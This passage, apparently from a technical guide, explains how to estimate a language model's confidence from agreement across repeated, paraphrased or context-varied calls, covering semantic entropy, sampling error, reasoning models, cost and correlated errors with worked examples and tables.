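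Grouping by exact wording would give very different results. Suppose the model writes "1932" three times, "It opened in 1932" twice and two other versions of the same date once each, and words its other three answers in three different ways. There would then be seven groups, an agreement of 0.3 and an entropy of 1.83.

Entropy figures from different papers often aren't comparable. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses logarithms to base 2, so five different answers have an entropy of 2.32 bits, nearly the same number as the 2.30 nats for ten different answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by $\log k$, which puts every result between 0 and 1. On that scale, the example scores 0.35.

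Entropy is also a property of the question rather than of any particular answer, so it would still be 0.80 if the system had shown the user 1935. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) instead uses the share of answers that match the one shown, which would be 0.2 for 1935. Tao and colleagues left repeated calls out of their comparison of 80 models partly because methods such as entropy score the question, and partly because of the cost.

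### From voting to semantic entropy

Researchers first used repeated calls to get better answers. In 2023 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published a method called *self-consistency*, in which a model works through a problem several times and the system returns the most common final answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that on a set of mathematics problems, a vote among eight answers reduced the error rate of a single answer by about a quarter. At that rate, a model that gets 90% right in one call would get about 92.5% right by voting. The share of answers that match the most common one then serves as a confidence score, with no further calls needed.

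Voting is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters. For answers in sentences, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that groups the answers by meaning and then computes the entropy over the groups. The method is meant to detect *confabulations*, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D.

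They drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped two answers together if each implied the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. To judge accuracy, they graded a separate answer drawn at a temperature of 0.1. They tested six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and simple mathematics. The models received no supporting documents.

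| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Model's own judgment of its answer, after seeing the alternatives | 0.698 |
| Entropy based on exact wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The main version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities. A simpler version, which counts the answers in each group as in the bridge example, did about as well, so the method also works when a provider hides those probabilities. The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including those a model repeats in every call, which semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider 0.790 a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. But the models tested are now old, and one rival method, the model's own judgment, seemed to improve with model size.

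Later variants try to avoid all-or-nothing grouping, which discards information about how similar two answers are, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) points out. One of them, kernel language entropy, uses a graded similarity for each pair of answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on five models and four datasets. Kernel language entropy was among the three best at detecting wrong answers, but its greater complexity brought no clear advantage, since the other two only estimated how many different meanings the model might produce.

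### Judging whether two answers mean the same

The grouping depends on the judge's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with human raters, though a much smaller model trained to detect implication can also work. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group until it finds a match. Ten answers therefore need between 9 and 45 comparisons, each made in both directions.

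If the judge is too strict about which answers mean the same thing, the model looks less confident than it is. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. Answers were grouped together only if each implied the other. Since the year doesn't imply the full date, these answers went into separate groups, and semantic entropy wrongly flagged a confabulation.

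A loose judge has the opposite effect. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a multilingual encoder and groups answers when the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.75. As with retrieved passages, changing a single date may barely affect the vector, so such a judge could group 1932 with 1935.

When a question has many right answers, disagreement between calls is weak evidence of error, even if a perfect judge compares the answers. Asked to name a French river, a model might answer the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône in three calls and be right every time. McCabe and colleagues included a small set of such questions, some with hundreds of acceptable answers.

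### Checking long answers claim by claim

Two biographies of the same person will almost never mean exactly the same thing, so a system has to check smaller pieces. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) draws several responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the first for consistency with the others. According to McCabe and colleagues, newer methods have consistently outperformed it.

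Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim, and averaged it over each claim's questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. They found that regenerating a biography sentence by sentence didn't work well, because one version might describe the person's family where another described their profession.

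*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes an approach that takes less compute because it reuses 25 responses to the original prompt. A small model classifies each response as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score is the entropy over those three groups. Entropy does not depend on which group is large, which is a serious flaw. If 24 responses contradict a claim and one supports it, the entropy is only 0.17 nats, the same as if 24 supported it and one contradicted it. Using the share of responses that support the claim would avoid this problem.

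### How many calls are enough

Agreement from a few calls is a rough estimate of how often the model would give an answer if asked indefinitely. If the true share is $p$, the standard error of the share in $k$ calls is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

If a model gives a particular answer on 70% of calls, the share measured from five calls has a standard error of about 0.20. All five calls will give that answer about one time in six, and exactly two will give it about one time in eight. Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls.

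Agreement is also biased upwards, because the system picks the largest group after seeing the answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 1932 or 1935. The true share of each is 0.5, but in five calls one of them must appear at least three times, so the measured agreement is at least 0.6.

| Calls | Standard error for a true share of 0.7 | Average agreement when two answers are equally likely |
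|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Entropy has the matching fault of being too low, because a small sample misses some of the meanings the model could produce. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this by comparing estimates from ten answers with a reference based on 100. They borrowed a correction from ecologists, who need to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ of $n$ answers are alone in their groups, the estimated chance that the next answer will have a new meaning is $f_1/n$. The standard correction sets $\hat C=1-f_1/n$ and calculates

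$$\hat H=-\sum_c\frac{\hat C p_c\ln(\hat C p_c)}{1-(1-\hat C p_c)^n}$$

The factor $\hat C$ shrinks each share to leave some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a group of that size would appear at least once in $n$ answers. For the bridge, one answer in ten is alone in its group, so $\hat C$ is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00. McCabe and colleagues estimate $\hat C$ differently, and their version came closest to the reference for every model and dataset. On biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8.

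*SENECA* (2026), which proposes another correction, notes that ten answers is a common choice in research. But the number can vary within a study. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) used 20 calls for most models, five for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three for DeepSeek-R1. Three calls allow very few different scores, so a threshold that suits 20 calls may not suit three.

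### Temperature and models that hardly vary

Agreement depends on the temperature as well as the model. Near a temperature of 0, almost every call gives the same answer, so agreement is close to 1 for every question. Higher temperatures make the answers vary more. Researchers typically use temperatures between 0.6 and 1, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the details of sampling mattered little. Still, developers should choose any agreement threshold using calls made at the temperature their system will use.

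Many providers don't let developers choose the temperature. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting when they call Claude Fable 5.2. According to a user's table on OpenAI's developer forum (*Request for Compatibility Matrix*), the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off. Developers who cannot change the temperature may have to introduce variation another way, such as by rewording the question.

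Some models' answers vary little even at a temperature of 1. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.99, five calls will all return it about 95% of the time, whether or not it is right. Suppose the calls are unanimous for 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Used as a yes-or-no signal, unanimity has an AUROC of only 0.60, because most pairs of right and wrong answers tie.

This may explain a result in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026). For Qwen3-30B on school mathematics problems, the AUROC of agreement rose only from 0.570 with two calls to 0.597 with eight. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.671 with a single call.

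Cacioli found a related pattern in Gemma 3 4B, which answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It was right all ten times on 48.2% of them, never right on 36.5%, and sometimes right on only 15.3%. Comparing the answers can still reveal such a model's errors if its wrong answers to a question differ, but not if it repeats the same wrong answer every time.

### What long reasoning changes

Reasoning models may consider and reject several possibilities before they answer. Much of the random variation then occurs in the reasoning, which largely determines the final answer. A system must therefore repeat the reasoning in every call. Regenerating only the last few words would produce high agreement even if a fresh attempt might have reached a different answer.

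Althoubi tested how reasoning affects the spread of answers by running two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with their reasoning switched on and off. Each answered 1,171 questions eight times in each mode. On 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. Some of that drop is simply because it made fewer mistakes. Althoubi therefore also calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

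$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and $n_a$ is how many of them give the wrong answer $a$. If two of three wrong answers are the same, $C$ is 1/3. Averaged over the mathematics problems, $C$ rose from 0.379 to 0.509 when the smaller model reasoned. It rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Nine of these had enough problems to repeat the check using only those the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, and $C$ rose in all nine.

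Reasoning thus removes many errors but makes the remaining ones harder to detect by agreement. The table shows the AUROC of agreement in each mode.

| Model | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B | Four other sets | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-32B | Four other sets | 0.893 | 0.830 |

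The loss is modest, and agreement did better without reasoning on only three of the five datasets. Del and colleagues saw the same tendency in another model, gpt-oss-20b, when they compared high and low reasoning effort using the same total number of tokens.

### Comparisons by kind of task

Del and colleagues compared agreement between calls with stated confidence on 17 tasks, using three open reasoning models. When they made several calls, they averaged the stated confidence from the calls that gave the most common answer. The table shows average AUROCs.

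| Tasks | Stated, 1 call | Agreement, 2 calls | Agreement, 5 calls | Agreement, 8 calls | Stated, 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
| Science and related subjects (8) | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.783 |
| Humanities and other subjects (6) | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.726 |

Outside mathematics, agreement needed about five calls to match a single stated confidence. With eight calls each, stated confidence did better on average in all three groups, but not on every task. On law questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.668, against 0.594 for stated confidence. Agreement also did better on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with 0.900 against 0.817, but there were only 60 problems.

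The methods ranked differently in a small model without long reasoning. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B with five samples per question. On TriviaQA, agreement had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.700 for a single stated confidence and 0.841 for token probability. On questions about a supplied passage, the figures were 0.758, 0.573 and 0.836. The comparison is rough because the methods did not all score the same answers. On TriviaQA, for example, accuracy was 51% in the agreement test and 61% in the token-probability test.

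Their agreement score also tended to be too low, averaging 0.38 on TriviaQA when half the answers were right. They used the average similarity between pairs of answers, which falls quickly when a few answers differ. In the bridge example, 70% of the answers are the same but only 22 of the 45 pairs agree, so a similar score would be 0.49.

These results fit the earlier findings that agreement was more informative than stated confidence in small Qwen2.5 models, and that stated confidence did much better in two recent models on easy trivia. A developer using a stronger model therefore has less reason to assume that agreement is the better signal.

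Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any of these signals can do, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. If its overall accuracy is $a$, it knows a share $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers. Althoubi shows that the highest possible AUROC is then

$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

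The first term is the share of right answers that did not come from guessing, which a perfect signal would rank above every wrong answer. The second covers the lucky guesses, which even a perfect signal could rank no better than chance. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% right on a set of hard science questions with four options, so the limit on AUROC was 0.735. Agreement's AUROC of 0.605 on that set looks less poor when compared with 0.735 than with 1.

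### Paying for the extra calls

Ten calls generate roughly ten times as much text as one, and with a reasoning model each call includes a full chain of reasoning. Sending the calls in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the cost. Providers may charge less for repeated input. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives the price of storing a prompt as 1.25 times the normal input rate, with a discount each time a later call reads it. If reading cost a tenth of the normal rate, using the same documents in ten calls would cost 2.15 times as much as sending them once at the normal rate. The discount helps most in RAG systems with long documents and short answers, and it doesn't apply to the reasoning.

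Judging whether the answers agree also takes extra computation, unless they are numbers or option letters. A system that needs only a measure of agreement can compare every answer with the most common one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) recommends this because it takes less computation than calculating entropy over all the groups. Developers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe to estimate semantic entropy without the repeated calls. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as designed to reduce computation while preserving detection quality.

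For other developers, asking for a stated confidence in each call may be the improvement that takes the least extra compute. In all three groups of tasks that Del and colleagues tested, averaging stated confidence with the agreement between two calls gave a higher AUROC than either signal alone with eight calls.

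## Agreement between paraphrased calls

Repeating a question word for word varies only the random draws, so any wording that steers the model towards a wrong answer does so in every call. A *paraphrased call* asks the same question in different words, so agreement between such calls also tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing.

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3. Asked "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?", the model answered no, with a probability of 92%. Jay-Z is more than 17 years older, so the answer is wrong, but repeating the same question would nearly always have produced it again. Four rewordings of the question produced two yeses and two noes. The model was about as sure when it answered yes as when it answered no, so its average probability over the five calls was still 92% and did not reveal the disagreement.

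Gao and colleagues say that repeating a question mainly measures the natural variety of acceptable answers (*aleatoric* uncertainty), while rewording it also reveals gaps in the model's knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides the methods in the same way. The division is loose, since a model that doesn't know when a bridge opened may well give two different dates when asked the same question twice.

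### Running the test

1. Write the paraphrases. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT produce all of them in one call, with an instruction that a question must remain a question.
2. Check that each one keeps the meaning. Names, dates, numbers and negations must survive, and a second model can judge whether both versions have the same answer. Any answer options, documents and formatting instructions should stay exactly as they were.
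3. Send every paraphrase in a separate call with no shared history. The calls can run in parallel. If they shared a conversation, the model would see its earlier answer and probably repeat it.
4. Group the answers by meaning, as with repeated calls, and judge them against the original question.
5. Measure the agreement and, if there are several calls per wording, work out how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

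A paraphrase can keep a question's meaning and still hint at the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing the probability of the correct answer after the original question and after the paraphrase. The average difference was close to zero. This check needs an answer key and token probabilities, so it is suited to development rather than to a running system.

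The system must also decide which answer to score. Gao and colleagues keep the answer $y_0$ to the original wording and compute its support among the answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ to the paraphrases:

$$c=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two answers, and $w_i$ is the similarity of paraphrase $i$ to the original question. This gives less weight to drastic rewordings, which are more likely to have changed the question's meaning.

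### Four wordings, five calls each

Suppose a system asks when each of two bridges opened, using four wordings and five calls per wording. The table shows how many calls answered 1932 and how many answered 1935.

| Wording | First bridge (1932, 1935) | Second bridge (1932, 1935) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0 | 4, 1 |
| B | 5, 0 | 4, 1 |
| C | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| D | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |
| All 20 calls | 15, 5 | 15, 5 |

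Agreement is 0.75 for both bridges. To find out where the disagreement comes from, let $p_w$ be the shares of the answers under wording $w$, $\bar p$ their average over the $W$ wordings, and $H$ the entropy. Then

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1W\sum_{w}H(p_w)}_{\text{within wordings}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1W\sum_{w}H(p_w)}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

The total entropy is 0.56 nats in both cases. For the first bridge, wordings A and B have an entropy of 0 and wordings C and D have 0.50 each, so 0.25 of the total is within wordings and 0.31 is between them. For the second bridge, 0.54 is within wordings and 0.02 is between them. The second model's answers vary under every wording. The first model's answer does not vary within wording A or wording B, so five repetitions of either would have produced an agreement of 1.

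A developer who sees the first pattern should read wording D before attributing the difference to a model error. Wording D might use the word "inaugurated", and the bridge's inauguration ceremony could have taken place three years after traffic began.

Chance alone also produces some difference between wordings. If the model gave 1932 three times in four whatever the wording, the part between wordings would still average about 0.09 in a test of this size. Shuffling the 20 answers at random among the four wordings shows how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed. For the first bridge, only about 2% of shuffles would split the answers as unevenly as the real test did.

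Separating the two parts requires at least two calls per wording. A system that needs only one agreement score can make one call per wording and try more wordings for the same money.

### The first results

Gao and colleagues tested their method, *sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification* (SPUQ), on five models, including GPT-4, with four sets of questions. It reduced the ECE by an average of 50% compared with existing methods. On a news summarization task, using SPUQ instead of ordinary repetition lowered the ECE from 0.393 to 0.214 for GPT-3 and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT. The benefit levelled off at around five altered calls.

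It's unclear how much of this comes from rewording, because SPUQ can also change the temperature. Gao and colleagues chose the settings on 30 sample questions. When they repeated this for GPT-4 on one dataset with five different samples, the best setting raised the temperature every time, by 0.3 or 1.3. A higher temperature lowers agreement on all questions, which by itself reduces the ECE of an overconfident system. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that both the rewording and the temperature change contributed.

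Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, isolated the effect of wording by having their models always output the most likely next token, so answers could differ only because the questions did. The method is meant for closed models, but they tested it on three open ones, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions and reworded each question ten times. They tried four styles of rewording, from swapping in synonyms to expanding the question with extra detail.

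The paper's main baseline gives every answer 100% confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 by definition and beating it means little. Token probability is a more useful comparison. With the most favourable rewording style chosen for each pairing of model and question set, agreement across rewordings had a higher AUROC than token probability in all nine pairings. For Mistral on a set of hard science questions, agreement reached 0.847, against 0.741 for token probability.

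But Mistral's accuracy on that set fell from 74% to 60%, because Yang and colleagues took the most common answer across the rewordings, and some rewordings had probably destroyed the question's meaning. The method's Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, was worse than that of token probability in seven of the nine pairings. A system can avoid this loss by showing the user the answer to the original wording and using the paraphrases only to score it, as Gao and colleagues do.

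Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of why rewording works. Let $m$ be the gap between the model's raw scores for its two leading answers. Each rewording shifts the gap by a random amount $\varepsilon$, and the model keeps its answer as long as $m+\varepsilon$ stays above zero. If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with spread $s$, then

$$P(\text{same answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}$$

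When $s=1$, this equals the probability that the model itself assigns to the leading answer over its rival. Agreement across rewordings would then recover a number that the provider hides. With a gap of 2, for example, it would be 0.88. But drastic rewordings presumably have a larger spread, and with $s=2$ the same gap gives an agreement of 0.73. The strength of the rewording therefore acts like a temperature setting, and a threshold chosen with gentle paraphrases will be too strict for drastic ones.

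Agreement may also work better when combined with token probability. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used five wordings of each of 7,731 facts and had small models choose from a fixed list of answers. Multiplying agreement by the average probability of the agreeing answers gave much better Brier scores than agreement alone (0.076 against 0.110 for Llama 3.1 8B). However, the paper scored the least confident of the five answers, which a real system would be unlikely to show its users.

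### Neutral sentences before the question

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) keep the question unchanged and put a short statement on the same topic before it. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and a remark that artists might release an EP in any year before a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019. The statements should neither reveal nor contradict the answer. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write them and discarded any that closely resembled an earlier one.

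They collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, at a temperature of 1, and compared the two sets. They call the result *cross-contextual consistency*, or C3. For short answers, if $p_a$ is the share of answer $a$ without the sentences and $q_a$ its share with them, then apart from a small correction for sample size

$$\mathrm{C3}=1-\frac12\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2$$

Suppose the model answers the plain question with 1932 in 27 of 30 calls and 1935 in the other 3. With the added sentences, it answers 1932 in 18 calls and 1935 in 12. The shares move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, so C3 is 1 − ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.91.

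The main test covered 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Llama 3, on six benchmarks. The table shows the average AUROC of each signal.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Repetition | Paraphrase | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
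| FActScore (biographies) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

Averaged across models, C3 did best on all six benchmarks, and paraphrase did slightly worse than plain repetition on each. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker paraphrase results to paraphrases that alter the question. For GPT-4.1, however, repetition beat C3 on SimpleQA, FActScore and HumanEval.

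They also tested cheaper sources of sentences on SimpleQA. Sentences from the small model Qwen3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.833, as good as sentences from GPT-4.1. Random snippets of web text gave 0.801, slightly above repetition. To check that the sentences were neutral, they compared the number of correct answers on the statistics questions with and without the sentences. Across 26 models, the differences centred near zero, so the sentences neither helped nor hurt overall, though individual sentences may have done either.

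### How far to trust the comparison

C3 uses 60 answers per question. Wu and colleagues don't give the value of $K$, the number of answers used for repetition and paraphrase, so readers can't tell whether the methods had equal numbers of calls. Agreement generally ranks answers better with more calls, so extra calls could account for some of C3's lead over repetition, which is between 0.015 and 0.079.

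The target also favours methods that use many samples. A question counts as right if the model answers it correctly at least half the time, so the AUROC measures how well a signal identifies questions the model usually gets wrong, but a user wants to know whether one particular answer is right. The near-random results for stated confidence are surprising, since five small open models averaged 0.702 in an earlier test with other questions.

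A more serious problem is that the paraphrase column differs from the repetition column more regularly than it would if the two came from separate experiments. In the detailed results for the arithmetic problems, paraphrase has an AUROC exactly 0.020 lower than repetition and an ECE exactly 0.015 higher for every one of the 16 models. On HumanEval and SimpleQA the shift differs from model to model, but for each model AUROC and ECE move in opposite directions by almost exactly the same amount. The statistics and biography benchmarks have little in common, yet for at least 13 models the change in ECE from repetition to paraphrase is the same on both to within 0.001. Until Wu and colleagues explain these patterns, the table is not good evidence that paraphrase is worse than repetition.

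C3's formula compares the two sets of answers but ignores disagreement within each set. A model that gave 60 different dates in 60 calls would get a perfect score of 1, because both sets are equally scattered. This is hard to reconcile with C3's results on SimpleQA. The models got most of those questions wrong and C3's average ECE was only 0.166, so its scores must have been mostly low.

A simpler version avoids the weakness by using the probability that an answer drawn from one set matches an answer drawn from the other, which is $\sum_a p_a q_a$. In the example with 1932 and 1935, it is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. A model that gave 60 different answers would score 0. On SimpleQA, this version had an AUROC of 0.813, nearly as good as C3's 0.823. It is the safer choice for a developer who wants to try the idea.

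No study described here compares repeating a prompt with paraphrasing it on current models, using the same number of calls and the same temperature. A developer can run that test fairly cheaply on a few hundred questions with known answers.

### Paraphrases that change the question

A published example from Yang and colleagues shows how a paraphrase can favour a wrong answer. The original question is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right option is saliva in the mouth. In the expanded version, the question is which organ or region begins the process "through enzyme secretion". Saliva also contains enzymes, so the answer is the same, but the new wording points towards two wrong options, "Enzymes in the stomach" and "Enzymes in the small intestine".

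This paraphrase could easily pass a check of meaning. In multiple-choice tests, comparing its words with the answer options would catch it. For open questions, a developer can ask the model that writes the paraphrases not to add facts or technical terms, and can favour synonyms and changes of sentence structure over expansion.

Bad paraphrases usually lower agreement and so cause false alarms, but they can also raise it. If every paraphrase contains the same hint, the model may give the same wrong answer each time, and the system will report high confidence. Weighting the paraphrases by their similarity to the original doesn't solve this, because a paraphrase that differs by one misleading word is still very similar.

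Rewording a prompt can also change a confidence score while the answer stays the same. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested five signals that need only one answer, including stated confidence and token probability, on nine models. They measured the standard deviation of each score across prompts with the same meaning. If four such prompts produce scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for one answer, the standard deviation is 0.11. Signals with good calibration or a good AUROC were not necessarily stable. Xia and colleagues left out agreement because it already needs several calls for each score, so the study doesn't show how much agreement would change with a new set of paraphrases.

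One remedy, which Gao and colleagues include as an option in SPUQ, is to average stated confidence over the wordings. When the answers differ, as in the Jay-Z example, the average mixes confidence in yes with confidence in no, so the system should average only over calls that gave the answer it shows.

### The order of the evidence

Models can be stable under paraphrase but still sensitive to the order of the material in the prompt. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gave two small OpenAI models evidence about three possible states and estimated how likely each state was from the probabilities of the models' response phrases. The estimates counted as stable if they stayed within a preset margin.

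| Change to the prompt | Stable, first model | Stable, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence moved before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

The test had only 24 scenarios with two repeats each, so the percentages are rough. It also measured changes in probability, which may be too small to change the answer. Still, moving the evidence had a larger effect than rewording it, even though moving it altered none of the information. In a smaller test, adding an irrelevant administrative sentence changed the estimates only slightly.

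A model that didn't use its evidence would look perfectly stable, so it matters that these models did use it. Removing some of the evidence made their estimates clearly less accurate, and contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction in at least 95.8% of cases.

A RAG system usually lists its passages by retrieval score, so every paraphrased call would present them in the same order. The calls could then agree only because the same passage always comes first. Shuffling the passages in some of the calls tests for this. A developer should test shuffling and rewording separately at first, to see which of them changes the answers.

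### Errors that some wording corrects

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact or because the question didn't bring it out. Kim and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, asking each one in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. An error is *correctable* if any variation produces the right answer, and *persistent* if none does and the model never expresses doubt. They call persistent errors "confabulations", though work on semantic entropy uses that word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary.

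The table shows how the errors divided when they used ten paraphrases.

| Instructions | Correctable | Persistent | Never right, some doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One added instruction allowed "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most errors were correctable in the weak sense that at least one paraphrase produced the right answer, which could be a lucky guess among many attempts. The median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. At 17%, ten paraphrases would include at least one right answer about five times in six, but right answers would almost never be in the majority. Paraphrasing can therefore reveal that an answer is unstable, but a vote among the paraphrased calls will seldom correct it.

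The drop in persistent errors from 36% to 4% calls for the same caution. A single "I don't know" in any variation moves a question into the last column, so the models may still have answered confidently most of the time.

The division of errors into types was fairly stable from about ten paraphrases on and agreed well with the division based on all 30. Further paraphrases can only turn persistent errors into correctable ones, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit on the true share.

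Kim and colleagues then tested 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving them only the original questions. Under the answer-only instructions, the seven methods based on uncertainty missed 34.2% of persistent errors and 35.6% of correctable ones. They corrected 29.5% of the correctable errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones. Methods that used outside knowledge did better on persistent errors, correcting about 20%. Searching for documents is therefore more promising than further rewording when an answer stays wrong however the question is phrased.

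A running system has no correct answers to compare against, so it cannot identify which type of error has occurred. It can check only whether the answers to paraphrased calls agree, and this check misses persistent errors, in which every wording leads to the same wrong answer.

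## Why answers that agree can still be wrong

Parallel calls to one model can agree on a wrong answer because their errors are not independent. The calls share the same weights and training data, and in a RAG system they usually receive the same passages. If the model has learned a wrong date for a bridge, or the search has returned a page with a wrong date, most of the calls will repeat it.

### What ten calls are worth

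Survey researchers have a formula for this problem, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. Score each call 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $p$ be the accuracy and $\rho$ the correlation between the scores of two calls across many questions. The average of $n$ scores then has the variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent calls would have a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The number of independent calls with the same variance as the correlated ones, the *effective number of votes*, is therefore

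$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, ten calls count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent votes. As the number of calls $n$ grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches $1/\rho$, which is 2 here, and never exceeds it.

For any one question, the calls are independent draws, so making more of them still measures agreement more precisely, as noted earlier, and shows more clearly which answer the model gives most often. The correlation arises across questions, because the model is reliably right on some and reliably wrong on others, as Gemma was in Cacioli's trivia test.

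Yi Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two calls per question are enough to estimate $\rho$, given a test set with known answers. If $\mu$ is the accuracy of a single call and $\nu$ the share of questions on which both calls are right, then

$$\rho=\frac{\nu-\mu^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

If a model is right 70% of the time and both calls are right on 60% of questions, $\rho$ is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.21 = 0.52. This calculation uses whether each call was right, not which answer it gave. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that correlating answers directly makes accurate models look redundant. For example, two perfect models always give the same answer.

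The formula assumes that all calls are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out. It also gives only the variance of an average, not the chance that all the calls are wrong at once. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions. The table lists the models that get each question wrong in two cases.

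| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
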